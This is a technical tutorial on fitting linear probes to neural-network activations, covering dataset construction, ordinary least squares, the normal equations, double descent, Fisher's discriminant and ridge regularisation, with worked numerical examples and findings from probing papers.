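# Linear probes for a single concept: least squares, regularisation and sigmoid outputs

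## What a linear probe is and what goes into it

A linear probe is a small regression model that predicts the value of one human-defined concept from the internal numbers of a trained neural network. The concept might be whether a sentence is true, how far north a city lies, or how many pawns one side is ahead in a game of chess. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs, use probes to find out whether a network carries information about a concept and at which stage of its computation. The prediction is a weighted sum:

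w·z + b = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

Here z is a list of d numbers from inside the network, w is a list of d weights, and b is a constant. Some probes then apply a function that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that its predictions are close to the right answers on a set of examples.

Most of this is ordinary statistics, except that the predictors are thousands of unnamed numbers that a training run happened to produce, rather than familiar variables such as age or income.

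### Activations and the frozen network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. Listed in a fixed order, they form the activation vector z, which has length d. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Each of its main layers produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so d is 16,384. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a separate vector for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries.

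Single entries of z rarely correspond to anything a person could name. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is one reason to fit weights on the whole vector rather than look for a "pawn neuron".

Fitting a probe does not change the network's parameters, which were learned in an earlier training run. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, which measure temperature at many places without changing it. If the probe's errors could adjust the network, the network would adapt to the concept, and a good score would only show that it could learn the concept when trained on it. The simplest way to prevent this is to run the network once, save the activations to disk and use only those to fit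 and test the probe.

### Concepts as functions

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, fixed in advance, that takes the network's input and returns a real number. One of their examples returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A difference in pawns takes whole-number values, and a chess engine's overall score for a position is continuous. Other concepts are naturally bounded, such as the share of a country's people who use the internet, which must be between 0 and 100 per cent. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, bounded all their numeric concepts by rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1.

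The concept value c is defined by the input alone, so the same labels can be used for every layer and every snapshot of the network during training. If the same fitting procedure does better at layer 10 than at layer 3, the difference comes from the activations.

It also leaves many decisions to whoever writes the function. A chess engine can compute c for millions of positions, but for a concept like "this sentence is about the environment", somebody has to write a rubric and pay annotators, because a search for words like "green" could also pick up sentences about traffic lights.

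### Building the dataset

That traffic light comes from Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, who fitted probes for three concepts from company reporting: environmental, social and governance content. They used four language models and 2,000 sentences per concept, each labelled 0 or 1 by expert annotators. They followed the usual procedure of running each of N inputs through the network and storing one activation vector next to the input's concept value. This gives a table with N rows and d columns, plus a column of N labels.

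The experimenter has to choose which layer to probe. Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the class of the picture. The error fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the last. But ResNet-50 was trained to predict that class, so one would expect it to be easiest to predict near the output. Other concepts are often easiest to predict from earlier layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Bürger and colleagues on true and false statements, in which the middle layers of Llama-3-8B gave the best predictions. After some preprocessing, a classifier on layer 12 of 32 was right 94% of the time on test statements. *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions* (2021) fitted about 164,000 linear regressions across 93 tasks on retinal images,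 and there too the middle layers generalised best. Researchers commonly fit a separate probe at every layer and compare the results. Hazenoot and colleagues instead fed the scores from nearly all the layers into a second regression.

A sentence of twenty tokens gives twenty vectors per layer, but the probe needs one. One option is to use the last token's vector, which in models like Llama is the only one that can reflect the whole sentence, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The others are to average the vectors or to take the largest value in each coordinate. Hazenoot and colleagues tried all three, and none seems to be best in general. Their best environmental probe used the last token (95.1% accuracy), while their best social and governance probes used the maximum (92.2% and 86.4%).

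The examples are then split into three sets. The training set is used to fit w and b, and the validation set is used to choose settings such as the layer or the token pooling method. The test set should be used only for the final score. In some comparisons, Hazenoot and colleagues used 1,000 sentences for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. In others, they rotated the test set through all 2,000 sentences.

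A random split into training and test sets is good enough when the examples are unrelated. When they come in groups of similar examples, a random split puts near-copies of training examples in the test set, and the score is too high. Gupta and colleagues split by country, so that every fact about a test country was new to the model. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a study of how a language model represents weekdays, split by document, using 16,879 excerpts for fitting and keeping 32,799 from other documents for analysis. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate chess positions but then sampled by position, so two positions from the same game could end up in different sets. They sampled 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, fewer than two per game on average, so the effect is probably small.

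If a binary concept is present in only 2% of inputs, a probe that always answers 0 is 98% accurate. McGrath and colleagues dealt with this by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. This reduced the amount of data they could use, and the smallest training set for a binary concept had 50,363 positions, compared with 100,000 for continuous concepts.

The last step is to standardise each coordinate i by computing its mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ over the training examples and replacing zᵢ with (zᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ. Coordinates can differ greatly in scale, which matters when the fitting procedure penalises large weights, because a coordinate with small values needs a large weight to have much effect. The validation and test examples are standardised with the same mᵢ and sᵢ. Computing these from all the data would let the test set influence the probe, though Hazenoot and colleagues,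 who recompute them for every training portion, describe this particular leak as minor. The probe is still linear in the original activations, with weights wᵢ/sᵢ and constant b − Σ wᵢmᵢ/sᵢ.

A probe's input can have more dimensions (d) than there are training examples (N). Gupta and colleagues had 1,000 dimensions and 260 countries, about 156 of them for training. Hazenoot and colleagues had 1,000 training sentences for vectors several times that long. The early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed, produce a few million numbers per image. A single probe on one of those layers would take up gigabytes, more than the network itself, so Alain and Bengio kept a random subset of the coordinates. A more serious problem than storage is that when d is larger than N, a weighted sum can usually match every training label exactly, even if the labels are random.

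### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists were fitting linear classifiers to brain scans well before anyone applied them to language models. In language processing, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach to two 2015 papers on word embeddings. A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers assigned to a word based on the contexts it appears in across a large body of text.

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, predicted grammatical properties such as part of speech, case and tense from word embeddings in seven languages. He used a linear classifier because the embeddings had many dimensions and because a linear classifier assigns each class a single convex region of the space, so high accuracy shows that the members of a class lie in the same region.

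Gupta and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each of 954 attributes of countries and cut the error of a simple baseline by around 30%. The regressions predicted latitude and longitude best. For a country's numeric ISO code, which is close to arbitrary, they did worse than guessing the mean. They predicted telephone calling codes well, even though these look just as arbitrary, because codes that start with 2 are mostly African and codes that start with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. The regression had very likely found geography rather than telephone codes, and probing has had this problem ever since.

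Alain and Bengio applied the method to deep networks in 2016. They fitted a classifier at every layer and called these classifiers "probes". Other groups did similar work on translation systems and sentence embeddings at about the same time.

### Why keep it linear?

A more flexible probe would often score higher. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or two hidden layers. The argument against using one starts from the fact that no layer can contain information about the input that the input itself lacks. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a dump of an image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but a person would recognise the danger only from the photograph. A network's layers change the form of the information, and a probe with unlimited flexibility cannot distinguish between forms, because with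 enough data it could find the lion in the bytes.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They fitted probes for part of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same each time the word appeared, and fitted the probes again. Nothing about English links a word to its random tag, so the probe has to memorise the pairing.

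| Probe | Part of speech, accuracy | Random tags, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% |

The probes are practically tied on the real task, but the large MLP is more than 20 points ahead of the linear probe on the random one. The MLP's success on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. The linear probe is less flexible than the MLP, but its many thousands of weights still let it memorise a lot, as its 71% accuracy on random tags shows.

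An MLP probe may compute a concept itself instead of reading it from the network. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations, such as one object being left of another, in the text half of the image-and-text model CLIP. In the early layers, an MLP scored higher than a linear probe, up to 0.214 on the paper's measure. But the same MLP scored 0.218 when given only a list of the words in the caption, so it was most likely working out the relation from the words, with no contribution from CLIP.

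Linear probes also have a practical advantage. Fitting one with the standard losses is a convex problem, so there are no bad local minima, and a difference between the probe results at two layers is not due to chance in the optimisation.

Pimentel and colleagues, as Belinkov reports, disagree with this conclusion. They hold that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a representation has about a property. They are right about that quantity, but the raw input would score at least as well on it as any layer, so measuring it is a strange way to study what the layers do.

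The stronger objection is that networks store some things nonlinearly, and a linear probe will miss them. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a 25-million-parameter model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while MLP probes got as few as 1.7% to 4.6% wrong in the deeper layers, according to the figures in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The same kind of MLP was wrong about 26% of the time on a network with random parameters, so it was not computing the board itself. The trained network seemed to represent the board in a form that no weighted sum could extract.

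*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and linear probes became highly accurate by layer 4. If mine is +1 and yours is −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's is −1, then the colour of a piece is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black. An MLP can compute this product, but a linear probe can't because its output is a weighted sum. The network had stored the board linearly all along, in terms of mine and yours rather than black and white.

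Relabelling doesn't always make a single probe work. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week, and the months, in circles. A weighted sum gives a position along one straight line, and projecting a circle onto a line makes its two halves overlap, so the days cannot come out evenly spaced from 1 to 7. Two linear probes, one for the sine and one for the cosine of the day's angle, would together give its position on the circle. Barez and colleagues list further counterexamples to the claim that networks represent concepts as linear directions, which they treat as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

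Linear probes missed little in several recent comparisons with MLP probes. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested both on tone of voice and similar cues at 19 layers of four audio-language models, and the MLP averaged 1.0 point below the linear probe. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), on students' misconceptions in mathematics, suggests that the difference depends on the amount of data. With 565 examples, the MLP did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, but by at most 0.032 in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. These comparisons cover only concepts that researchers thought to test, using labels that seemed natural to them. The choice of labels can matter: a network's representation of the Othello board looked nonlinear until someone tried different ones. A low score from a linear probe is therefore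 poor evidence that the network lacks the concept.

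## Fitting a probe by ordinary least squares

Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the w and b that make the sum of squared errors on the training examples as small as possible. With zₙ for the activation vector of example n and cₙ for its concept value, that sum is

L(w, b) = Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)²

Because the errors are squared, one error of 0.4 adds as much to the loss as sixteen errors of 0.1. Squaring has a statistical justification. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes that if the concept values are a linear function of the activations plus normally distributed noise of constant variance, the least-squares weights are also the maximum-likelihood weights. The practical argument is probably more important. The derivative of a square is linear, so we can find the best weights just by solving a set of linear equations.

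### The normal equations

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to every parameter is zero. For b this gives 2 Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ) = 0, so the errors must sum to zero, and

b = c̄ − w·z̄

where c̄ and z̄ are the training means. The fitted probe always predicts the mean concept value for the mean activation. Putting this b back into L turns each error into w·(zₙ − z̄) − (cₙ − c̄). One can therefore subtract the means first, fit w without an intercept, and work out b at the end.

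Let Z be the table of centred activations, with N rows and d columns, and let c now stand for the column of N centred concept values. The objective becomes L(w) = ‖Zw − c‖², the squared length of the error vector, and its gradient is 2Zᵀ(Zw − c). Setting that to zero gives the normal equations:

ZᵀZ w = Zᵀc

These are d equations in d unknowns. L is convex, so any solution is a minimum. If no column of Z is a weighted sum of the other columns, ZᵀZ has an inverse and there is exactly one solution:

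w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀc

ZᵀZ divided by N is the covariance matrix of the activations, and Zᵀc divided by N contains the covariance of each coordinate with the concept. With a single coordinate, the formula reduces to covariance divided by variance, the slope of an ordinary regression line. The inverse of ZᵀZ corrects for correlations between coordinates when there are many, so that two neurons carrying the same information are not counted twice.

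ZᵀZ has d² entries, about 268 million for AlphaZero's 16,384-dimensional layers, and the computation needed to invert it grows with d³. But ZᵀZ does not depend on the concept, so someone who wants probes for a hundred concepts at one layer can invert it once and reuse the result.

### A worked example

We use a network with two-dimensional activations and four training examples. The table lists the concept values and the predictions calculated below.

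| Activation | Concept value | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (2, −0.5) | 0.7 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| (−2, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| (−2, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The activations already have mean zero. The concept values have mean 0.5, so the centred values are 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4.

The first diagonal entry of ZᵀZ is 2² + 2² + 2² + 2² = 16 and the second is 4 × 0.5² = 1. The off-diagonal entries are 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each weight can be worked out separately. The entries of Zᵀc are

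2(0.5) + 2(0.2) − 2(−0.3) − 2(−0.4) = 2.8

0.5(0.5) − 0.5(0.2) + 0.5(−0.3) − 0.5(−0.4) = 0.2

The weights are 2.8/16 = 0.175 and 0.2/1 = 0.2. The mean activation is zero, so the intercept is the mean concept value, 0.5. The probe is therefore 0.175z₁ + 0.2z₂ + 0.5.

Every error is 0.05 in size, so the squared errors sum to 0.01. The squared distances of the concept values from their mean sum to 0.54. On the data used for fitting, R², the share of the variance that the probe accounts for, is therefore 1 − 0.01/0.54, or about 0.98.

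The second weight is larger, but the first coordinate affects the prediction more. Moving from −2 to 2 along the first coordinate changes the prediction by 0.7, while moving from −0.5 to 0.5 along the second changes it by 0.2. The raw weights don't show this difference because they depend on the units of each coordinate.

For a new activation (6, 0.5), the probe predicts 0.175 × 6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.65. If the concept is a probability or a share, this prediction is impossible because the value cannot exceed 1, but the squared-error objective does not enforce that limit. A sigmoid output keeps predictions between 0 and 1.

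### Least squares as a projection

The four concept values also form a point, c, in a four-dimensional space with one axis per example. Each column of Z is a vector in the same space. The predictions Zw are a weighted sum of those columns, so in this example they always lie on a plane. OLS picks the point on that plane closest to c. At that point the error vector c − Zw is perpendicular to every column of Z, so Zᵀ(c − Zw) = 0. These are called the normal equations because "normal" is an old geometrical word for perpendicular.

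In the example, the error vector is (0.05, −0.05, −0.05, 0.05). Its dot product with the first column, (2, 2, −2, −2), is 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and the second column also gives zero. The errors happen to equal 0.05 times z₁z₂, a product that a linear probe cannot represent, like the piece colours in Othello-GPT.

The projection matrix is H = Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ. Statisticians call it the hat matrix because it turns the labels c into the predictions ĉ. Each diagonal entry measures how strongly an example's prediction depends on its own label. The diagonal entries add up to d, or d + 1 if H includes the intercept. In the four-point example, they are all equal and add up to 3, so each is 3/4.

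This gives a quick way to test a probe on data it was not fitted to. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, derives the errors a probe would make on left-out examples from a single fit to all the data. When one example is left out at a time, its error is the ordinary error divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's diagonal entry. For each of the four points this is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 in size. Fitting only the last three points confirms this for the first. The plane through them predicts 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the first point instead of 1.0. The squared left-out errors sum to 0.16, which lowers R² from 0.98 to 0.70. In Treder's simulations the shortcut was up to 1,000 times faster than refitting a two-class probe for every split.

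### Weights along low-variance directions

Suppose the centred concept values really are a linear function of the activations plus noise, c = Zw* + ε, where the noise terms are independent with variance σ². Substituting this into the solution gives

w = w* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε

The fitted weights are right on average, and their covariance matrix is σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹. In directions where the activations hardly vary, ZᵀZ is small and its inverse is large, so the fitted weights have high variance.

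In the four-point example, the two weights have variances σ²/16 and σ². Dividing the sum of squared errors by N − d − 1 gives an estimate for σ² of 0.01/1, so σ is about 0.1. The first weight is 0.175 with a standard error of 0.025, and the second is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. These standard errors are very rough because there is only one degree of freedom. Raising the first concept value from 1.0 to 1.1 moves the weights to 0.1875 and 0.25, so the second weight shifts four times as far as the first.

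Real activations have correlated coordinates, but one can always rotate the axes to the principal directions, along which the activations are uncorrelated. ZᵀZ is then diagonal, as in the example. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, use this to write the OLS weight on each principal direction v as a simple ratio:

w_v = cov(v, c) / var(v)

In a finite sample, a direction v unrelated to the concept still has a small covariance with it by chance. This covariance is typically about s_v s_c/√N, where s_v is the standard deviation of the activations along v and s_c is that of the concept. Least squares divides the covariance by the variance s_v², which gives a spurious weight of about s_c/(s_v√N). If one unrelated direction has a ten-thousandth of the variance of another, its spurious weight is typically a hundred times as large.

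Standardising each coordinate does not help. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.9999, the variance along the direction of their difference is still only 0.0001. If ZᵀZ is invertible, OLS also gives the same predictions with or without standardisation, because the weights adjust to cancel the change of scale.

Emneby and colleagues fitted an OLS probe for people's year of birth to 8,000 activation vectors from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, an older open language model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions per layer. The variance of the activations was 0.021 along the probe's direction and 25,570 along the top principal direction. They also measured the covariance of each principal direction with birth year, and 3,976 of the 4,096 covariances were within three standard errors of zero.

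Badly determined weights may do little harm to predictions, because an error in a weight matters only as far as the activation varies along that direction. With many more examples than dimensions, the squared error in w_v is about σ²/(N s_v²). Multiplying by the variance s_v² gives a contribution to the squared prediction error of about σ²/N, which is the same for every direction, however small its variance. This holds only while new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs. If the standard deviation along a low-variance direction is ten times larger in a new set of texts, that direction's contribution is a hundred times larger.

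A probe can therefore predict well even when most of its weight lies in a direction with almost no variance. Emneby and colleagues found an extreme case in a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states, where the concept was the probability of each state given the sequence so far. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. Sampling noise can't explain this, because they fitted the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The direction had a tiny covariance with the concept, and OLS divided it by the even smaller variance, which produced a large weight. On a separate held-out split, an OLS probe's squared error was still about a tenth of that of a probe with a ridge penalty. The weights were therefore good for predicting the concept, but that doesn't justify interpreting their direction.

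### More dimensions than examples

When N is smaller than d, ZᵀZ has no inverse. *RAPTOR* (2026), which proposes a penalised probe, describes having few examples in a high dimension as typical of work on language models. *Before the Choice* (2026), for example, trained a probe on 2,625 examples with 5,376-dimensional activations. After centring, 2,625 vectors can vary in at most 2,624 independent directions, so the training data do not vary in at least 2,752 others.

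If u is one of those directions, then Zu = 0, and w + u gives the same training predictions as w. The normal equations therefore have infinitely many solutions. Unless some of the activation vectors are redundant, every solution fits the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a training R² of 1 is not evidence that the activations encode the concept.

The problem appears even if we keep only the first and last of the four points. Their activations are (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), their concept values are 1.0 and 0.1, and the intercept is 0.55. Both points give the same condition, 2w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.45, which the weights (0.225, 0) and (0, 0.9) both satisfy. For the omitted activation (2, −0.5), whose true value is 0.7, the first pair of weights predicts 1.0 and the second predicts 0.1.

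The usual choice is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Any solution splits into a part that is a weighted sum of the training activations and a part at a right angle to all of them. The second part has no effect on the training predictions and only makes w longer, so the shortest solution leaves it out. That means w = Zᵀa for some list of N numbers a. Substituting into Zw = c gives ZZᵀa = c, and hence

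w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹c

which is the formula that Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, derive by constrained optimisation. (With centred data the rows of Z sum to zero, so ZZᵀ is itself singular and a pseudoinverse has to replace the inverse.) In the two-point case the answer is about (0.212, 0.053), which predicts 0.95 for the omitted activation.

Common least-squares software returns this solution by default. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent on the squared error also converges to it if the weights start at zero and the step size is small enough. Each step adds a weighted sum of training activations to w, so w stays in their span.

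The shortest solution is not guaranteed to be the best one. It gives zero weight to every direction that is missing from the training data, including any that carry information about the concept. It also depends on the scale of each coordinate, because rescaling a coordinate changes which weight vector is shortest. Standardising the activations therefore changes the predictions, which it does not do when N is larger than d.

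### The peak in test error

Adding training examples can make a probe fitted by minimum-norm least squares worse. Nakkiran (2019) demonstrates this with simulated data in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. He kept the dimension at 1,000, drew inputs with equal variance in all directions, gave the true weight vector length 1 and the label noise a standard deviation of 0.1, and varied the number of training examples, N. As N increased, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at N = 1,000, then fell again.

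His approximate formulas separate two sources of error. One is the part of the true weight vector that lies in directions the training examples do not cover. The other is label noise that the fit has turned into weights. In this setting they add up as follows, where 1.00 is the error of a probe whose weights are all zero:

| Training examples | Missing directions | Fitted noise | Total excess error |
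|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Increasing the number of examples from 900 to 990 makes the probe five times worse, which leaves it useless. Discarding 90 examples would undo most of this decline.

The cause is the low-variance problem again. Once there are 999 examples, a new vector in 1,000 dimensions lies almost entirely in directions they already cover. Its squared length is about 1,000, of which only about 1 is in the remaining direction. The fit has to match the new label exactly, including its noise, and can do so only by changing the weight on that direction. Because the data barely vary there, the weight has to be large. Far fewer examples can be matched in many ways, some of them with small weights.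 When there are far more than 1,000 examples, the fit no longer has to match every label, and the extra examples show how much the activations vary in each direction.

Schaeffer and colleagues break the noise term into a product of three factors for each direction: one over the spread of the training data along it, how far the test input extends along it, and how much of the unexplained part of the labels lines up with it. The error becomes very large only when all three are large, and the peak disappears if any one of them is removed. They found a sharp spike in error at N = d on all three real datasets they tried, which covered life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. A ridge penalty removes the peak by keeping the first factor bounded.

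Hastie and colleagues give a general result for N larger than d. Write γ for d/N. As N and d grow together, the excess error of OLS approaches

σ² γ/(1 − γ)

whatever the true weights are and however the variance is spread over the directions, provided that no direction's variance is close to zero. Adding the noise σ² in the test labels themselves gives a total test error of σ²/(1 − γ). The training error moves the other way, to σ²(1 − γ), because the fit absorbs a share d/N of the noise. Test error should therefore exceed training error by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

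The errors of the birth-year probe in Llama-2-7B closely match these formulas. Emneby and colleagues trained one version on 80% of their 8,000 prompts, so γ was 4,096/6,400 = 0.64, and the formulas predict a held-out error 7.7 times the training error. With birth year scaled to variance 1, the squared error was 0.05 in training and 0.38 on held-out prompts, a ratio of 7.6. Both errors imply a σ² of about 0.14. At that noise level, a fit to all 8,000 prompts should have a training error of about 0.067, which is what they report.

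In terms of R², let R*² be the score that the best possible linear weights would get. The formula then becomes

held-out R² ≈ 1 − (1 − R*²)/(1 − d/N)

For the birth-year probe, the best linear weights would reach an R² (R*²) of about 0.86, but the OLS probe scored only 0.62 on held-out data. OLS beats guessing the mean only if d/N, the ratio of dimensions to examples, is smaller than R*². If R*² is 0.5 and the layer has 4,096 dimensions, OLS needs more than 8,192 examples. McGrath and colleagues' 100,000 positions for 16,384 dimensions are ample by this standard, and OLS would raise the unexplained variance by about 20%.

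The formula also shows that OLS can distort comparisons between networks. With 5,000 training examples, it multiplies the unexplained variance by 1.3 for a network with 1,024-dimensional layers and by 5.5 for one with 4,096-dimensional layers. A probe on the smaller network could therefore score higher even if the larger network represents the concept better.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the result depends on how the data are distributed. The simulated inputs in the table vary equally in all directions, but real activations do not. Hastie and colleagues show that when the true weights line up with the highest-variance directions, minimum-norm fits can do very well with d far above N, and in one of their models the error keeps falling as dimensions are added. Whether a given concept lines up this way has to be tested. The peak can also move. If the activations vary in only 500 of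 4,096 directions, the dimension that determines the peak's position is 500. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) is about peaks that occur where examples outnumber dimensions.

Machine-learning researchers began calling this curve "double descent" around 2019, but it is much older. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to experiments in 1989 by Vallet and colleagues, who trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data. Later work called this method the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant.

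### OLS on 0/1 labels and Fisher's linear discriminant

The name comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. In 1936, as Zhang (2026), in *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*, recounts, Fisher asked which weighted sum of several measurements best separates two groups, in the sense of making the difference between the group means as large as possible relative to the standard deviation within the groups. The answer is the direction

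S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations of the examples with and without the concept. S is the within-class scatter, the sum over all examples of (z − m)(z − m)ᵀ, with m the mean of the example's own class. It is proportional to the pooled covariance matrix. If the two classes differ equally in two uncorrelated coordinates and one coordinate has four times the within-class variance of the other, it gets a quarter of the weight.

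Fisher's criterion mentions neither regression nor squared errors. Even so, OLS on labels of 0 and 1 gives the same direction. The proof takes a few lines. Let N₁ and N₀ be the class sizes, δ = m₁ − m₀ and k = N₁N₀/N. After centring, the label is N₀/N for each positive example and −N₁/N for each negative one, so

Zᵀc = N₁(N₀/N)m₁ − N₀(N₁/N)m₀ = kδ

The total scatter of the activations is the scatter within the classes plus the scatter between them:

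ZᵀZ = S + kδδᵀ

The normal equations become (S + kδδᵀ)w = kδ. Since δᵀw is a single number, the second term on the left is a multiple of δ, and moving it to the right gives

Sw = k(1 − δᵀw)δ

so w = k(1 − δᵀw) S⁻¹δ. It remains to check that the factor in front is positive, as otherwise the probe could point the wrong way. Multiplying both sides by δᵀ and writing q for δᵀS⁻¹δ, which is positive, gives δᵀw = kq/(1 + kq). That lies between 0 and 1, so the factor is positive.

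Treder proves the identity for any two numerical codes, so using labels of +1 and −1 changes only the length of w and the intercept. *Varying Coefficient Linear Discriminant Analysis for Dynamic Data* (Bao and Liu, 2022) gives a version for whole populations. The proof requires S to be invertible, so it does not cover the case of more dimensions than examples.

The number δᵀw is the gap between the probe's average predictions for the two classes, and equals R² on the training data. If 10% of the examples are positive and R² is 0.4, the average prediction is 0.46 for positives and 0.06 for negatives. A cut-off of 0.5, which looks natural for 0/1 labels, would then miss more than half of the positives if their predictions are spread symmetrically around their mean. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would be 0.26. Treder notes that the regression intercept and the usual discriminant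 cut-off agree when the classes are of equal size, and that any difference between them doesn't affect measures that depend only on how the probe ranks the examples.

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, S⁻¹δ estimates the best direction any classifier could use. In Zhang's simulations, Fisher's direction and logistic regression agree when the covariances are equal. If the covariances differ, S⁻¹δ is not guaranteed to estimate the best direction.

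Fisher's discriminant has the same weakness as OLS when d is large, because it inverts the same kind of matrix. Bao and Liu cite a 2004 result by Bickel and Levina that it can do no better than random guessing when the dimension is much larger than the sample size. Its accuracy on the training data will look much better. Zhang gives a formula for the average squared separation between two normally distributed classes along the fitted direction. For 500 positive and 500 negative examples in 500 dimensions, with no real difference between the classes, it comes to about 4, so the two class means appear to be two standard deviations apart. A probe with that separation would classify roughly 84% of its training examples correctly and about 50% of new ones.

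## Ridge and lasso penalties

OLS fails in high dimensions because it has to invert ZᵀZ when some of that matrix's eigenvalues are zero or close to it. Ridge regression gets round this by adding a cost for large weights. With centred activations and concept values, it minimises

‖Zw − c‖² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ, the penalty strength, sets how much they count against the fitting error. The gradient is 2Zᵀ(Zw − c) + 2λw. Setting it to zero gives

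w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀc

where I is the identity matrix. The only change from OLS is that λ is added to each diagonal entry of ZᵀZ, which raises every eigenvalue by λ. None of them was negative, so the inverse now exists for any number of examples and dimensions, and there is exactly one solution.

The statisticians Hoerl and Kennard proposed ridge regression in 1970. When two coordinates nearly duplicate each other, many combinations of weights fit almost equally well, so the likelihood has a long, nearly flat ridge. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) traces the name to that ridge and adds that numerical analysts call the method Tikhonov regularisation.

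Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used this formula to predict the latitude and longitude of almost 40,000 places from the activations of Llama-2 models. Each probe had between 4,096 and 8,192 weights per coordinate. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the equivalent formula w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹c takes less computation because it inverts an N × N matrix. For 2,625 examples in 5,376 dimensions, the inversion takes about a ninth of the computation.

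### Shrinkage by singular value

The singular value decomposition splits Z into perpendicular directions v in activation space. Each v comes with a singular value s and a unit vector u that has one entry per example. The square of s is the sum of the squared activations along v, or N times their variance. As Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows, the ridge weight along v is

s (u·c) / (s² + λ)

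With λ = 0 this is the OLS weight, (u·c)/s. Ridge therefore multiplies each OLS weight by

s² / (s² + λ)

If s² is much larger than λ, this factor is close to 1 and the weight hardly changes. If s² is much smaller than λ, the weight shrinks almost to zero.

In the four-point example from the previous section, ZᵀZ has diagonal entries 16 and 1, so the singular values of Z are 4 and 1. With λ = 4, ridge multiplies the OLS weights by 16/20 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2, which reduces them from 0.175 and 0.2 to 0.14 and 0.04. The second weight was the larger and is now less than a third of the first.

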